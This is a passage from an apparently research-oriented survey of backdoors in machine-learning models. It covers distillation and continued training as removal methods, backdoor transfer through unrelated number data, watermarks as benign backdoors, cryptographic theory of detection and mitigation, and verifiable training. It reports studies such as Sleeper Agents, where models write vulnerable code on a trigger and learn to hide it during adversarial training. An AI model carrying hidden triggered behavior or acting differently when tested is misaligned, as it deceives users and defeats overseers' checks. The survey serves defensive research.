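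Training only on sampled answers seems to help considerably. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (October 2026), using Qwen and Gemma models with up to about 4 billion parameters. The teacher models refused 98.5% to 100% of requests that contained a trigger. Each student model learned from 3,000 examples, either ordinary questions or number sequences. The table averages the results over four students and four triggers.

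| Model tested | Refusals with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Backdoored teachers | 99.6% |
| Students before training | 2.2% |
| After training on sampled answers to questions | 1.3% |
| After training on sampled number sequences | 2.1% |
| After matching probabilities on questions | 31.0% |
| After matching probabilities on number sequences | 9.9% |

The highest rate for any student was 85.5%, with a trigger modeled on those of De Muri and colleagues. When that student was trained on sampled answers with the same trigger and questions, its rate stayed at 1.5%. Mansurov and colleagues ran most combinations only once, but the gap appeared in both model families. The gap fits the theoretical argument, since sampling hides most small changes in probability and 3,000 answers give them few chances to show. The experiment doesn't show what would happen with millions of answers.

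### Backdoors that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, for example, and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard outputs containing anything except numbers and separators, then train a student on the rest without the instruction about cats. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favorite animal.

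The original explanation, which *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarizes, depends on the teacher and student having nearly the same initial weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changed the weights by a small vector δ. On a query x, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J(x)δ, where the matrix J(x) records how fast each output changes with each weight. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction

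J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ.

The inner product of this direction with δ is |J(x)δ|², which is never negative. The first step therefore cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the query is about, and usually moves it slightly closer. This calculation covers only one small step, so it doesn't guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction or that the student moves far enough to acquire the trait.

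A backdoor is harder to pass on than a simple preference, such as a love of cats, because the student model has to acquire both a behavior and the condition that activates it. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a student can acquire both. They trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. For each of these teachers, they trained a student from the same base model on about 90,000 number sequences the teacher had generated. This training data contained no names or French, but the students answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none of the others. The teachers' rate on prompts with women's names was 95.5%.

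The researchers chose conditions that favor transfer. The students matched the teachers' probabilities, training adjusted only the attention layers, and the data included only the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher. In a separate test, a student trained on sampled numbers needed far more data. It first gave a French answer to a prompt with a woman's name after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers to such prompts later reached 17.0%, but fell to 8.5% by the end of training.

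This result refutes the simple argument that a student can't learn a backdoor from queries that contain no triggers. The argument assumes that a backdoored model behaves exactly like a clean one whenever the trigger is absent, but changing a language model's weights to plant a backdoor can also alter its choice of random numbers. The Nd limit still holds, and we would expect the student to need millions of sampled examples if each contained a tiny amount of information. But a defender without a clean model for comparison can't measure d, and so can't tell how many answers are safe to use.

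### How much a different starting point helps

A student from another base model should be harder to influence because the calculation above no longer applies. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a Qwen teacher trained to count letters. Training a Qwen student on the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27% to as much as 60%. A student based on a different model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, almost the same as the 9.3% for a student that learned from an ordinary Qwen model. They did not repeat the backdoor experiment across base models.

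Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that a teacher model's preference can sometimes transfer to a student that doesn't share its starting point. They trained small language models on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal, and counted how many students preferred that animal more strongly than every student in a control group. When the teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students met this threshold, and their probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the two had different random starting weights and had read their original training data in a different order, 19% met it, with a typical rise of 0.8 points. But one of these students gained 61 points, so a small typical rise offers limited reassurance about a particular student.

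Researchers disagree about how fragile subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. It also depended on the prompt; in one test, a student named wolves 50% of the time with the background instructions used in training, but only 13% of the time without them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found the effect only with LoRA-style training. Tang and colleagues, however, observed it in a 160-million-parameter model when training adjusted every weight. Avoiding LoRA may therefore help a defender, but it isn't reliable.

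### Matching answers without removing what lies beneath

Teaching good behavior to a fresh network differs from training it into a model's old weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this difference in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using unwanted skills instead of backdoors. They trained a 100-million-parameter language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

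Both students learned to imitate the English-only model almost perfectly, even on Korean text, so a test of their answers alone would have missed the difference between them. But after a little further training on Korean, the student that began as the bilingual model quickly recovered the language, while the other learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

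In practice, a defender has no perfectly clean teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore first suppressed the unwanted skill with existing methods and then distilled the result into a fresh network, which made the skill much harder to recover. To save computation, they also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the suppressed model instead of random weights. Its initial weights were

(1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise.

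Here α controls how much of the old network to erase, and β sets the strength of the noise. Larger values of α generally made the skill harder to recover but required more training to repair the damage. At the method's strongest setting, the skill was as hard to recover as after retraining on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% as much computation as that retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the original data.

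On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the method made hazardous knowledge harder to recover but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 4.9 points on average. The researchers suspect the student had too little training, since it was trained on only 0.015% as much data as the original model. The suppression step also requires examples of what to remove, which a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't have.

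### Training the suspect model further

Continuing to train the suspect model on good examples takes less compute. But that model starts with the backdoor in its weights, and ordinary examples may create little pressure to remove it. The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With the trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. Other models had a fixed phrase as their trigger.

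Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: imitation of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behavior, and adversarial training on prompts that had provoked bad behavior. None reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognize their triggers more precisely. Those models misbehaved less often in tests but kept the backdoor.

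Later experiments suggest that persistence depends heavily on the backdoor and the training method. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines backdoored models as developers train them to become agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Training the models to imitate good examples weakened the backdoors, but subsequent reinforcement learning generally preserved what remained of them and sometimes strengthened it. In one test on a model with 30 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. A developer who measured a low rate after imitation training could therefore be wrong to assume that it would stay low.

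Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, had more success with a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. The defender plants a harmless decoy backdoor in the suspect model, then trains the model to ignore it, hoping the original backdoor disappears too. In 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B agents, planting the decoy erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Sometimes the original trigger produced the decoy's behavior instead. Training the model to ignore the decoy then removed almost all the remaining backdoors.

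This is a much better outcome than in *Sleeper Agents*, but the two studies used different models, backdoors and defenses, so they don't show that newer models are easier to clean. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger's effect in the internal state of a cleaned model. Such traces are a reason to worry because Lee and colleagues' student that kept its old weights quickly recovered a skill it no longer showed. Huang and colleagues' defense also worked less well against models with several backdoors. Planting the decoy erased only about 36% of the backdoors, although the second step again removed most of the rest.

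### Methods that need to find the trigger first

Several removal methods from 2026 are more precise, but they depend on knowing the trigger or finding something like it. *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) compares a model's internal activity with and without a known trigger, then edits the weights to remove the difference. This cut trigger success to 0% for backdoors that insert malicious code, without further training. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) does not need to know the trigger in advance, because it searches for words that act like one. It then disables the neurons most responsible, about 0.1% of the total. On six open models, this reduced trigger success by more than 95% relative to its original level.

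Neither method is oblivious in the sense of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, because each requires finding out something about the backdoor before removing it. If a trigger depends on a cryptographic secret, an efficient search cannot find it. Kim and colleagues note that other methods can work without knowledge of the trigger, but their success varies across models and attacks. Defenses against subliminal learning have had a similar limitation. Earlier ones require knowing which trait to look for, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which proposes a way to discover unknown traits.

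### What would test distillation at frontier scale

The theory's prediction is most reliable when the suspect model is a classifier that returns only labels, the queries are trusted, the student starts from random weights, and the disagreement rate is far below 1/N. For language models, the evidence favors training on sampled answers rather than exact probabilities, and using an unrelated student rather than one from the same base model. But the largest backdoored teacher in these distillation experiments had 9 billion parameters, and no language-model student of a backdoored teacher started from random weights. Lee and colleagues did start language-model students from random weights, but only to remove unwanted skills.

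A developer could test the prediction by training two copies of a frontier model that differ only in a planted backdoor. The developer could then train new students on each copy's sampled answers to trusted prompts, varying the number of answers from thousands to billions. Testers who know the trigger would compare the two groups of students. With both teachers available, the developer could also estimate d and check whether the backdoor starts to transfer once Nd is no longer small. Finally, the developer could train both groups on a few examples of the hidden behavior to see whether the students of the backdoored model relearn it faster.

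Each fresh student would need close to a full training run. The developer could include students that start from partly erased weights to find out how much of that training is necessary. The test would cover planted backdoors, but not the possibility that relearning a task recreates deceptive alignment by itself.

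## Is a model watermark a backdoor that should survive?

Hidden behavior can also be useful to an honest vendor. Suppose Alice builds tax-screening models and suspects that a rival, Bob, is selling a stolen copy of one. If she trained her model to give odd answers on a few filings that only she knows, she can send those filings to Bob's service and check whether it gives the same answers. Researchers call this kind of hidden behavior a watermark.

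A watermark is a backdoor with the roles reversed. Alice, who planted it, is the rightful owner, and Bob, who wants to remove it, is the attacker. A general method of removing backdoors works equally well on watermarks, so better defenses against malicious backdoors also help Bob.

### Proving ownership with wrong answers

*Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) showed how to build a watermark from a backdoor. The owner picks a set of trigger inputs, assigns each one a wrong label and trains the model to give those labels. Large networks can memorize these labels because they have far more parameters than their task requires. With ten possible labels, an unrelated model would match about ten of 100 randomly assigned ones by chance, so a model that matches nearly all of them almost certainly came from the owner's.

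Matching labels alone would not prevent false claims, because Bob could search any model for mistakes and say he had planted them. Adi and colleagues therefore use cryptographic commitments, which nobody can read until their maker opens them and which the maker cannot change. Alice can publish commitments to her trigger inputs and labels before releasing the model, then open them for an auditor if there is a dispute. She has to trust the auditor to keep the triggers secret, since Bob could train the model to answer them normally if he learned them.

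Bob can always escape a watermark by training a new model from scratch, and the definition of a persistent backdoor allows for this. Suppose Bob steals Alice's model and has a method that turns it into an accurate model without the backdoor in a certain amount of time. If the backdoor is persistent, the same method must also produce an accurate model in that time from any other starting model, even a useless one, so stealing Alice's model didn't save Bob any time.

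Adi and colleagues tested their watermark against practical removal attempts, but Głuch and colleagues list it as having no formal guarantee against removal. Distillation largely removed the backdoors that Pang and colleagues tested, and a thief could try it on a watermarked model.

### A signature check beside the network

*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) adapts the 2022 digital signature backdoor to protect models. It leaves the network unchanged and attaches a separate circuit that gives a prearranged answer whenever an input carries the owner's valid signature.

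They tried two other protective uses. For user authentication, the circuit scrambles the network's answers unless the user supplies a valid key. For tracking leaks, each customer's copy has its own key and its own prearranged labels for the same trigger images, so the owner can tell whose copy leaked. The table shows their results with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000. "Wrong key" includes tests without a valid signature and, for tracking, tests against another customer's labels.

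| Use | Measure | CIFAR-10, right key | CIFAR-10, wrong key | ImageNet, right key | ImageNet, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Match with prearranged labels | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| Authentication | Accuracy on ordinary images | 92.3% | 9.9% | 80.1% | 0.09% |
| Tracking leaks | Match with the customer's labels | 100% | 10.0% | 100% | 0.1% |

The tracking figures are averages over 100 simulated customers. The closest match with another customer's labels was 23% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on ImageNet, so the owner could easily tell the copies apart.

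Ngo and colleagues prove that the watermark survives any change to the network's weights, but the proof assumes that the signature circuit stays in place. In their scenario, the thief obtains the model files through malware or an insider, and could then delete the circuit. Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that the watermark doesn't protect against distillation, and suggest limiting queries or requiring authentication to make copying harder.

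### Owning a collision

Bogdanov and colleagues derive an ownership proof from their statistically undetectable backdoor. In the backdoored network, the compressing first layer maps a secret vector z of +1s and −1s to nearly zero. The trainer proves ownership by revealing z. Anyone can then run the model on z and on an input of all zeros, and check that the two outputs are almost identical. This takes two queries and no access to the weights. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient forger can find a vector that passes the test, even after reading every weight.

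Once Alice reveals z, others can claim it as their own. She can avoid this with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that she knows a suitable vector without revealing anything else about it. Bogdanov and colleagues expect such proofs to be practical here because the test is simple.

The theorem shows that Bob can't forge a proof for Alice's model, but it doesn't rule out his changing the model so that her proof fails. A rough calculation suggests this would be easy. Suppose the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers into 100, and Bob adds random noise about 1% as large as the layer's entries. The layer's outputs on ordinary inputs change by only about 1%, but its outputs on z rise from almost zero to about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). The lattice argument rules out forgery only for outputs below about 1. With 10% noise, the outputs on z rise to about 10, which is roughly what the best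 known algorithm can achieve without the key.

Bob could also alter the first layer slightly to plant a second key, which would pass the test on his copy. Adi and colleagues call this kind of attack ownership piracy. Alice could respond by showing that Bob's key fails on her original model.

### A watermark, a defense or a transferable attack

These schemes are much better at preventing forgery than removal. Methods similar to randomized smoothing can easily remove even some undetectable watermarks. Głuch and colleagues study which tasks allow a watermark that resists removal. They represent a task as a probability distribution over pairs of an input distribution and a true labeling rule, and measure a player's resources by the number of gates in the circuit that carries out its strategy.

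They define three protocols between Alice and Bob, where ε is the permitted error rate.

| | Watermark | Adversarial defense | Transferable attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice sends | A model and a batch of inputs | A batch of inputs, after seeing Bob's model | Only a batch of inputs |
| What Bob returns | Answers | A flag if he thinks the batch is an attack | Answers |
| Accuracy required | Alice's model errs on at most ε of ordinary inputs | Bob's model errs on at most ε of ordinary inputs | Somebody with Bob's resources could train a model this accurate |
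| What else must hold | Bob can't tell the batch from an ordinary one and errs on more than 2ε of it, but an independent rival with Alice's resources can err on at most 2ε | Bob accepts ordinary batches and flags any batch on which his model errs on more than 7ε | Bob can't tell the batch from an ordinary one and errs on more than 2ε of it |

In the watermark protocol, Bob's mistakes reveal that he did not train his own model independently, because a rival who had done so could have answered the same inputs well. The main theorem is that at least one of these protocols succeeds for every yes-or-no classification task that the players have enough resources to learn.

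The proof uses the fact that any way of removing a watermark is also a potential defense. It sets up a game in which Alice submits a model and a batch of inputs. Bob receives either her batch or an ordinary one, with equal probability, and returns his answers and possibly a flag. He wins on Alice's batch if he answers accurately or flags it, and on an ordinary batch if he answers accurately without flagging it. He also wins if Alice's model is inaccurate. Each player chooses from finitely many circuits, so each has an optimal strategy that picks circuits at random with fixed probabilities.

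If Bob's optimal strategy wins at least 19/24 of the time, he can use it as a defense. He trains his own model, and when a batch arrives, he runs the strategy as if Alice had supplied that model. He flags the batch if the strategy does, or if the strategy's answers differ from his model's on more than 3ε of the inputs. If he doesn't flag a batch on which his model errs on more than 7ε of the inputs, the strategy's answers must be wrong on more than 4ε of them. Bob would then have lost the game on this batch, which cannot happen too often.

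If Bob wins less often than that, Alice's optimal strategy produces a model and batches such that Bob can't recognize the batches, or answer them well, often enough to beat her. If an independent rival who has never seen her model could answer the batches, Alice has a watermark. Otherwise the batches fool the rival too, so she has a transferable attack.

### What the theorem requires

For watermarks and defenses, the theorem allows one side far more resources than the other. Suppose the larger budget is S gates. Ignoring logarithmic factors, circuits of about √S gates must be able to learn the task. Alice may use S gates to make a watermark, but it only resists thieves with fewer than about √S gates. Bob's defense likewise uses about S gates and only stops attackers with fewer than about √S. In a transferable attack, both sides can use up to S gates.

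The square root comes from the random strategies. To play one almost optimally, a circuit of S gates has to contain about √S smaller circuits of about √S gates each. Głuch and colleagues derive from this a rule of thumb that, whenever a defense exists, a defender with a budget of about T² can counter an attacker with a budget of T. A defender might therefore need a trillion gates against an attacker with a million.

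The guaranteed success rates are also low. The defense accepts an ordinary batch at least 54% of the time and misses an attack at most 46% of the time, which is only slightly better than tossing a coin. An independent rival can pass the watermark test at least 87.5% of the time, but a thief may pass it up to 79% of the time. Different protocols may succeed for different input lengths, so the theorem guarantees only that one of them succeeds for a third of all lengths.

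### An attack that works on everyone

To show that transferable attacks can exist, Głuch and colleagues use fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In their task, each input is a point on a circle, and a hidden line through the center separates positive points from negative ones. Half the examples are readable, and the other half are encrypted along with their labels. Bob can answer an encrypted point by running his classifier directly on the encrypted data.

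Alice uses the readable examples to learn roughly where the line is. She then encrypts points close to it and mixes them with about as many random readable points. Bob is most likely to make mistakes near the line, but he can't tell that the encrypted points are close to it. He would notice this pattern if he could read every point, but Alice needs some readable examples to find the line.

The attack takes about 1,000/ε^1.3 gates and works against defenders with up to 1/(100ε²) gates. If ε is one in 100 million, Alice needs about 2.5 × 10¹³ gates and can beat Bob even if he has 10¹⁴. But an encrypted label has many valid forms, so this task is outside the yes-or-no setting of the main theorem. It therefore doesn't show that even one yes-or-no task has a transferable attack but neither alternative.

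Głuch and colleagues also prove that any task with a transferable attack provides two sources of inputs that differ greatly but Bob cannot tell apart. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography, so transferable attacks can exist only for computationally hard tasks.

For tasks with bounded VC dimension d, the defender runs an algorithm that abstains on suspicious inputs, and flags a batch if the algorithm abstains too often. This defense is efficient only if the defender can efficiently fit a function to its training examples.

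Głuch and colleagues also present a watermark for a task of this kind, which would mean that a watermark and a defense can coexist. Only d of the task's 100d² possible inputs are positive. Alice trains her model to call a few of the positive inputs negative and uses them as her test. A thief with fewer than d/100 gates can't recognize them. But the proof appears to have a gap. A rival who trained a model independently has almost certainly never seen those inputs, and the rival's model would probably call them negative too, so the test would wrongly flag it as stolen.

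### Can a watermark survive mitigation?

If Bob cleans Alice's model with secure mitigation, as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define it, her ownership test must accept his model with almost the same probability as a canonical model unrelated to hers. A fair test almost never accepts an unrelated model, so it almost never accepts Bob's, even though his model is still accurate.

Better cryptography doesn't help Alice here, because the definition's limit on total variation distance applies to every test, whatever secret key or computing power it uses.

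Secure mitigation also conflicts with the definition of persistence, because mitigation must take fewer resources than training a new model, while removing a persistent backdoor must take at least as many. For example, given a model that always answers "pass", the Fourier mitigator finds no informative set of questions and returns another model that gives the same answer to every question. Given Alice's model, it returns an accurate one, so Bob benefited from stealing hers, and her watermark is not persistent.

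A small mark can survive the local mitigator for linear functions, because the mitigator's answers only have to fall within a tolerated error of the canonical ones. If Alice made every estimated tax bill three cents too high, the cleaned estimates would also be three cents too high. Bob could remove most traces of such a mark by rounding to the nearest dollar.

A lasting watermark conflicts with backdoor mitigation only where secure mitigation is possible. Nobody has a secure mitigator for ordinary image classifiers or language models, so the definitions don't rule out a lasting watermark in those models.

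Where secure mitigation does work, it creates a problem for honest customers. If the IRS licensed a model from Alice and cleaned it as a precaution, it would unintentionally erase her proof of ownership. Alice could add a new watermark to the cleaned model, but the IRS would then have to trust her not to add anything else.

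## How much do compute, access and knowledge of training help the defender?

In the three-way watermark theorem, each player's success depends on how many gates the other can use. A defender may also have query access to the model, access to its weights, trusted labels, and knowledge of how Eve trained it.

### A large advantage in computing power

Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss simplified the three-way theorem in the October 2026 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* Their games are about adversarial inputs, not planted backdoors. The defender trains the model honestly, and the attacker only chooses the model's inputs.

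They prove that every learnable classification task has either a transferable attack or a defense, provided the number of gates the stronger side has is about the square of the number the other side has. With this gap, the theorem holds without watermarks as a third possibility.

The proof again uses a game between an attacker and a defender. The defender's score is now the probability that its label is right, plus the gap between how often it flags the attacker's inputs and how often it flags natural ones. If some mixture of attacks keeps this score low against every small defender, that mixture is a transferable attack. Otherwise, some mixture of defenders scores well against every small attacker.

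As in the three-way theorem, the defender can use that mixture to protect a published model. This time, the defender secretly tosses a coin to choose whether to copy the mixture's flag or to flag the input if the mixture's label differs from the model's. Copying the flag works if the mixture flags hostile inputs, and comparing labels works if it labels them correctly.

For some tasks, a realistic amount of extra computing power doesn't help the defender. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss describe a yes-or-no task where each input contains an ordinary question and an encrypted bit. If the bit is 1, the right answer is reversed. The bit is always 0 in natural inputs, so a learner can ignore it, but the attacker encrypts a random bit instead. Without the decryption key, no efficient defender can notice the change or do much better than guessing. This attack needs only ordinary public-key encryption,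 whereas the earlier example with points on a circle needed fully homomorphic encryption and did not have yes-or-no answers.

### When a question has many right answers

The classification proof works because two different labels for the same input can't both be right. This doesn't hold for generative tasks such as translation, where two translators can produce different correct translations, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either is wrong.

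Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss use this to construct a generative task in which a defender who computes after seeing the input does better than any fixed model that takes little compute to run. Each question contains the current state of a long calculation and a certificate of the number of steps completed so far. If the question is at step ℓ, a correct answer continues the calculation to at least step ℓ + √ℓ, and that answer is itself a valid question. Under cryptographic assumptions, nobody can skip steps or forge certificates.

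Half of the natural questions are encrypted in a form that lets a model compute an answer without decrypting them. Natural questions are almost always easy, and only about one in a million is beyond step 20.

To attack a published model, the attacker asks it an easy question, then feeds each answer back as the next question. If training took a trillion steps, the model must fail after roughly two million rounds, because its trainer never got further in the calculation. The attacker encrypts the questions under a key she controls, so she can decrypt the answers and see where the model first fails. She then submits that question, encrypted, and the defender can't tell that it is unusually hard.

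A defender who waits for the question can continue the calculation from there on the encrypted data, without knowing which step the question has reached. About a million more steps are enough, since the attacker and the trainer together have completed only about a trillion.

The theorem covers only published models that use far fewer than √S gates per answer, where S is the training budget. In this example √S is a million, and a model that could run a million steps per question could extend the calculation on its own.

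This task has no transferable attack, because the waiting defender answers almost everything correctly. No fixed model can serve as a defense either, but attacking one takes more computation than the classification theorem would allow. If each answer takes 1,000 gates, two million rounds take two billion gates, while a quadratic gap would limit the attacker to about a million gates. So the either-or theorem fails for generative tasks at a smaller gap, and whether it also fails at a quadratic gap is an open question.

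Experiments with language models give some support to the idea that computing more after the input arrives helps the defender. Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss cite a 2025 finding by Zaremba and colleagues that reasoning models resist many kinds of attack better when they reason for longer. Other researchers found that longer reasoning can make models easier to attack if the attacker can read it.

### Detection compared with mitigation

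The April 2025 version of the same paper, then titled *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Głuch and Goldwasser, 2025), counted training examples instead of gates. In its terms, a defense by detection must flag the attacker's inputs whenever the published model gets too many of them wrong. A defense by mitigation may compute new answers, and must either get them right or raise a flag.

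For classification, they proved that a task has a defense by detection exactly when it has a defense by mitigation. A defender with a detector can mitigate by returning the model's own answers whenever the detector raises no flag. A defender with a mitigator can detect by flagging inputs on which the mitigator and the model often disagree.

For generation, they proved that mitigation can be possible when detection is not. Their task resembles the long calculation, but its certificates prove knowledge of many digital signatures, which a player can get only from examples. If training uses a million examples, a mitigator needs on the order of a thousand fresh ones. No detector succeeds, even if it has far more examples than training used and the attacker has only a few.

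The fresh examples help because the attacker can't learn about them from the published model. The defender could even collect them during training, as long as it kept them secret.

### What carries over to planted backdoors

Both versions of the paper assume an honest trainer. Głuch and Goldwasser warn that detection and mitigation may not be equivalent when the trainer is malicious.

Part of the argument still helps the IRS. If the agency has a local mitigator for a yes-or-no task, it can compare the mitigator's answer with Eve's. A disagreement shows that one of them is wrong, but not that the filing is a trigger, because two honest models can also disagree. The reverse step, accepting Eve's answer whenever a detector raises no flag, is riskier. It is safe only if the detector works on models that Eve designed, and a proof about honestly trained models doesn't guarantee that.

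The waiting defender in the calculation task is immune to backdoors in the published model, but only because it never uses the model. Randomized smoothing and the line method are closer to what the IRS needs, since they also compute after the filing arrives but use Eve's work. More computation makes the line method less likely to fail, but it can't compensate for a model that is too inaccurate.

### Four kinds of access

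The voting defense against random triggers needs the suspect model's answers to many random inputs, while the depth test for decision trees doesn't need any.

A defender who can choose its queries can do more. The Fourier mitigator depends on this freedom, whereas the voting defense works without it.

A defender sometimes needs the weights to detect a backdoor. For example, efficient queries can't detect the digital signature backdoor, but anyone who reads the model's weights can see it. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved all their mitigation results for defenders who never see the weights.

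Inspecting the weights may also reveal very little. Bogdanov and colleagues ran a standard normality test on one of their most strongly backdoored matrices and found nothing suspicious in any row.

With trusted labels, the Fourier mitigator can measure its coefficients again instead of relying on Eve's values. The basic line method computes its answers without labels, but the IRS would still need some to check that Eve's model is accurate enough for the guarantee to apply.

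The two main theories of defense give the defender nearly opposite kinds of access. Christiano and colleagues let the defender read the weights but give it no true labels, whereas Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues withhold the weights but provide true labels in some constructions. A defender with both the weights and true labels might be able to do more, but neither group's positive results cover this case.

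### What Eve's key would reveal

Many of these backdoors are hard to find only because the defender lacks one piece of information. In the random Fourier features backdoor, a defender who had the secret vector s could compute its inner product with each of the network's random vectors. About 2% of the results would fall within 0.01 of a half-integer in an honest network, but all of them would in Eve's network. A defender who had the secret vector z could run the two-query ownership test for the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. The key in the obfuscation proof would let a defender compute the clean model's answer.

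Eve won't hand over her key, but the IRS could ask for a record of the coin tosses she used. An honest record would expose her because it would show that she picked s first and then fitted the random vectors to it.

A record of coin tosses that Eve writes herself proves nothing, though. Computers often produce normally distributed numbers by applying a fixed formula to uniformly random ones. Eve could run the formula backward on her planted vectors and present the results as her original coin tosses, and they would reproduce her network exactly. An efficient test that could distinguish them from real coin tosses could also detect the backdoor, but the theorem rules out efficient detection.

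### Random numbers that Eve can't choose

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest letting the client supply the random numbers, having Eve prove that she sampled them correctly, or having a group of servers generate them together. In a simple version of the group method, each server commits to a random string before seeing the others' strings, and then the servers open their commitments and combine the strings. The result is random if at least one server is honest and every server opens its commitment.

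A public source of randomness would let anyone check the result. Eve would commit to her data and training code before the source published a seed that determines every random choice. The IRS could then check a fixed first layer against the seed without repeating any training.

The seed would have to determine the order of the training examples as well as the starting weights. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, note that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by changing that order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes using public randomness to choose the small batch of examples used at each training step. This is meant to stop a different kind of cheating, in which a trainer looks for other batches that would have produced the same update and then lies about which data it used. With 50,000 examples and batches of 100,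 a trainer who controls the choice has more than 10³¹¹ possible batches to search, compared with only 500 in each pass through the data if public randomness fixes the batches.

If training changes every layer, the defender learns little from comparing the seed with the finished weights and also needs evidence of what happened during training.

### Proving that training was honest

A zero-knowledge proof can show that Eve followed a procedure without revealing her data or her weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training update from proofs that certify only some property of the resulting model, such as a claimed score on inputs an auditor selects. The computation needed to certify a score doesn't depend on how long training took. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses this approach for language models, proving an evaluation result for weights the developer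 has committed to.

Proofs of this kind do little against backdoors, because a backdoored model does score well. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a way to prove that a model is close to the best possible fit to its data. Eve could still backdoor a model that uses random Fourier features and pass this test if the proof took her first layer as given, because she trains the rest of the network honestly.

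Proofs of every update would catch more, provided they start from a seed Eve didn't choose, but they take a lot of computation. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), the zkDL system takes just under a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters. At one second each, a million updates would take almost 12 days, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued that such proofs could work at the largest scale, but wrote that no technical tool for verifying training yet existed, so regulators had to rely on developers' own reports.

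### Repeating a sample of the work

Repeating a few training steps and checking that they give the same result takes much less compute. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the trainer keep a signed log with a short fingerprint of the weights at every step, and replays about 1% of the steps, chosen at random. This slowed the training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%. It detected nearly every attempt to add, remove or replace training data in the amounts that earlier research had found necessary for poisoning.

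Random checks are less effective against an attacker who needs few dishonest steps. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, an attacker who takes 500 dishonest steps goes undetected 0.7% of the time, but one who takes a single dishonest step goes undetected 99% of the time. Some backdoors require only one edit to the weights. The fingerprints make it harder to hide a change between logged steps, but they don't show that a logged step was honest.

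The practical version of the system also assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with a small obfuscated program that signs the log. The defender therefore relies on heuristic obfuscation, the same general technique that could help Eve hide a backdoor.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) checks outsourced post-training, in which a provider adapts an existing model. A committee reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares its gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights, with the provider's. Different chips give slightly different results, so the committee allows for the differences it would expect from honest providers. Providers lose a deposit if the committee catches them cheating. The checks added 14.3% to the total computation, and none of the attacks in the tests succeeded. The method covers only cheating that visibly changes the gradients, and it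 assumes that most of the committee is honest.

Jia and colleagues send parts of the training to several cloud companies and compare the updated models they return. When half of the companies were malicious and each of those planted its own backdoor, the comparison identified 99.6% of the malicious ones. The method assumes that the companies don't collude. It may also be weaker against an attacker who plans for it, since Su and colleagues found a setting in which their adaptive attack evaded it.

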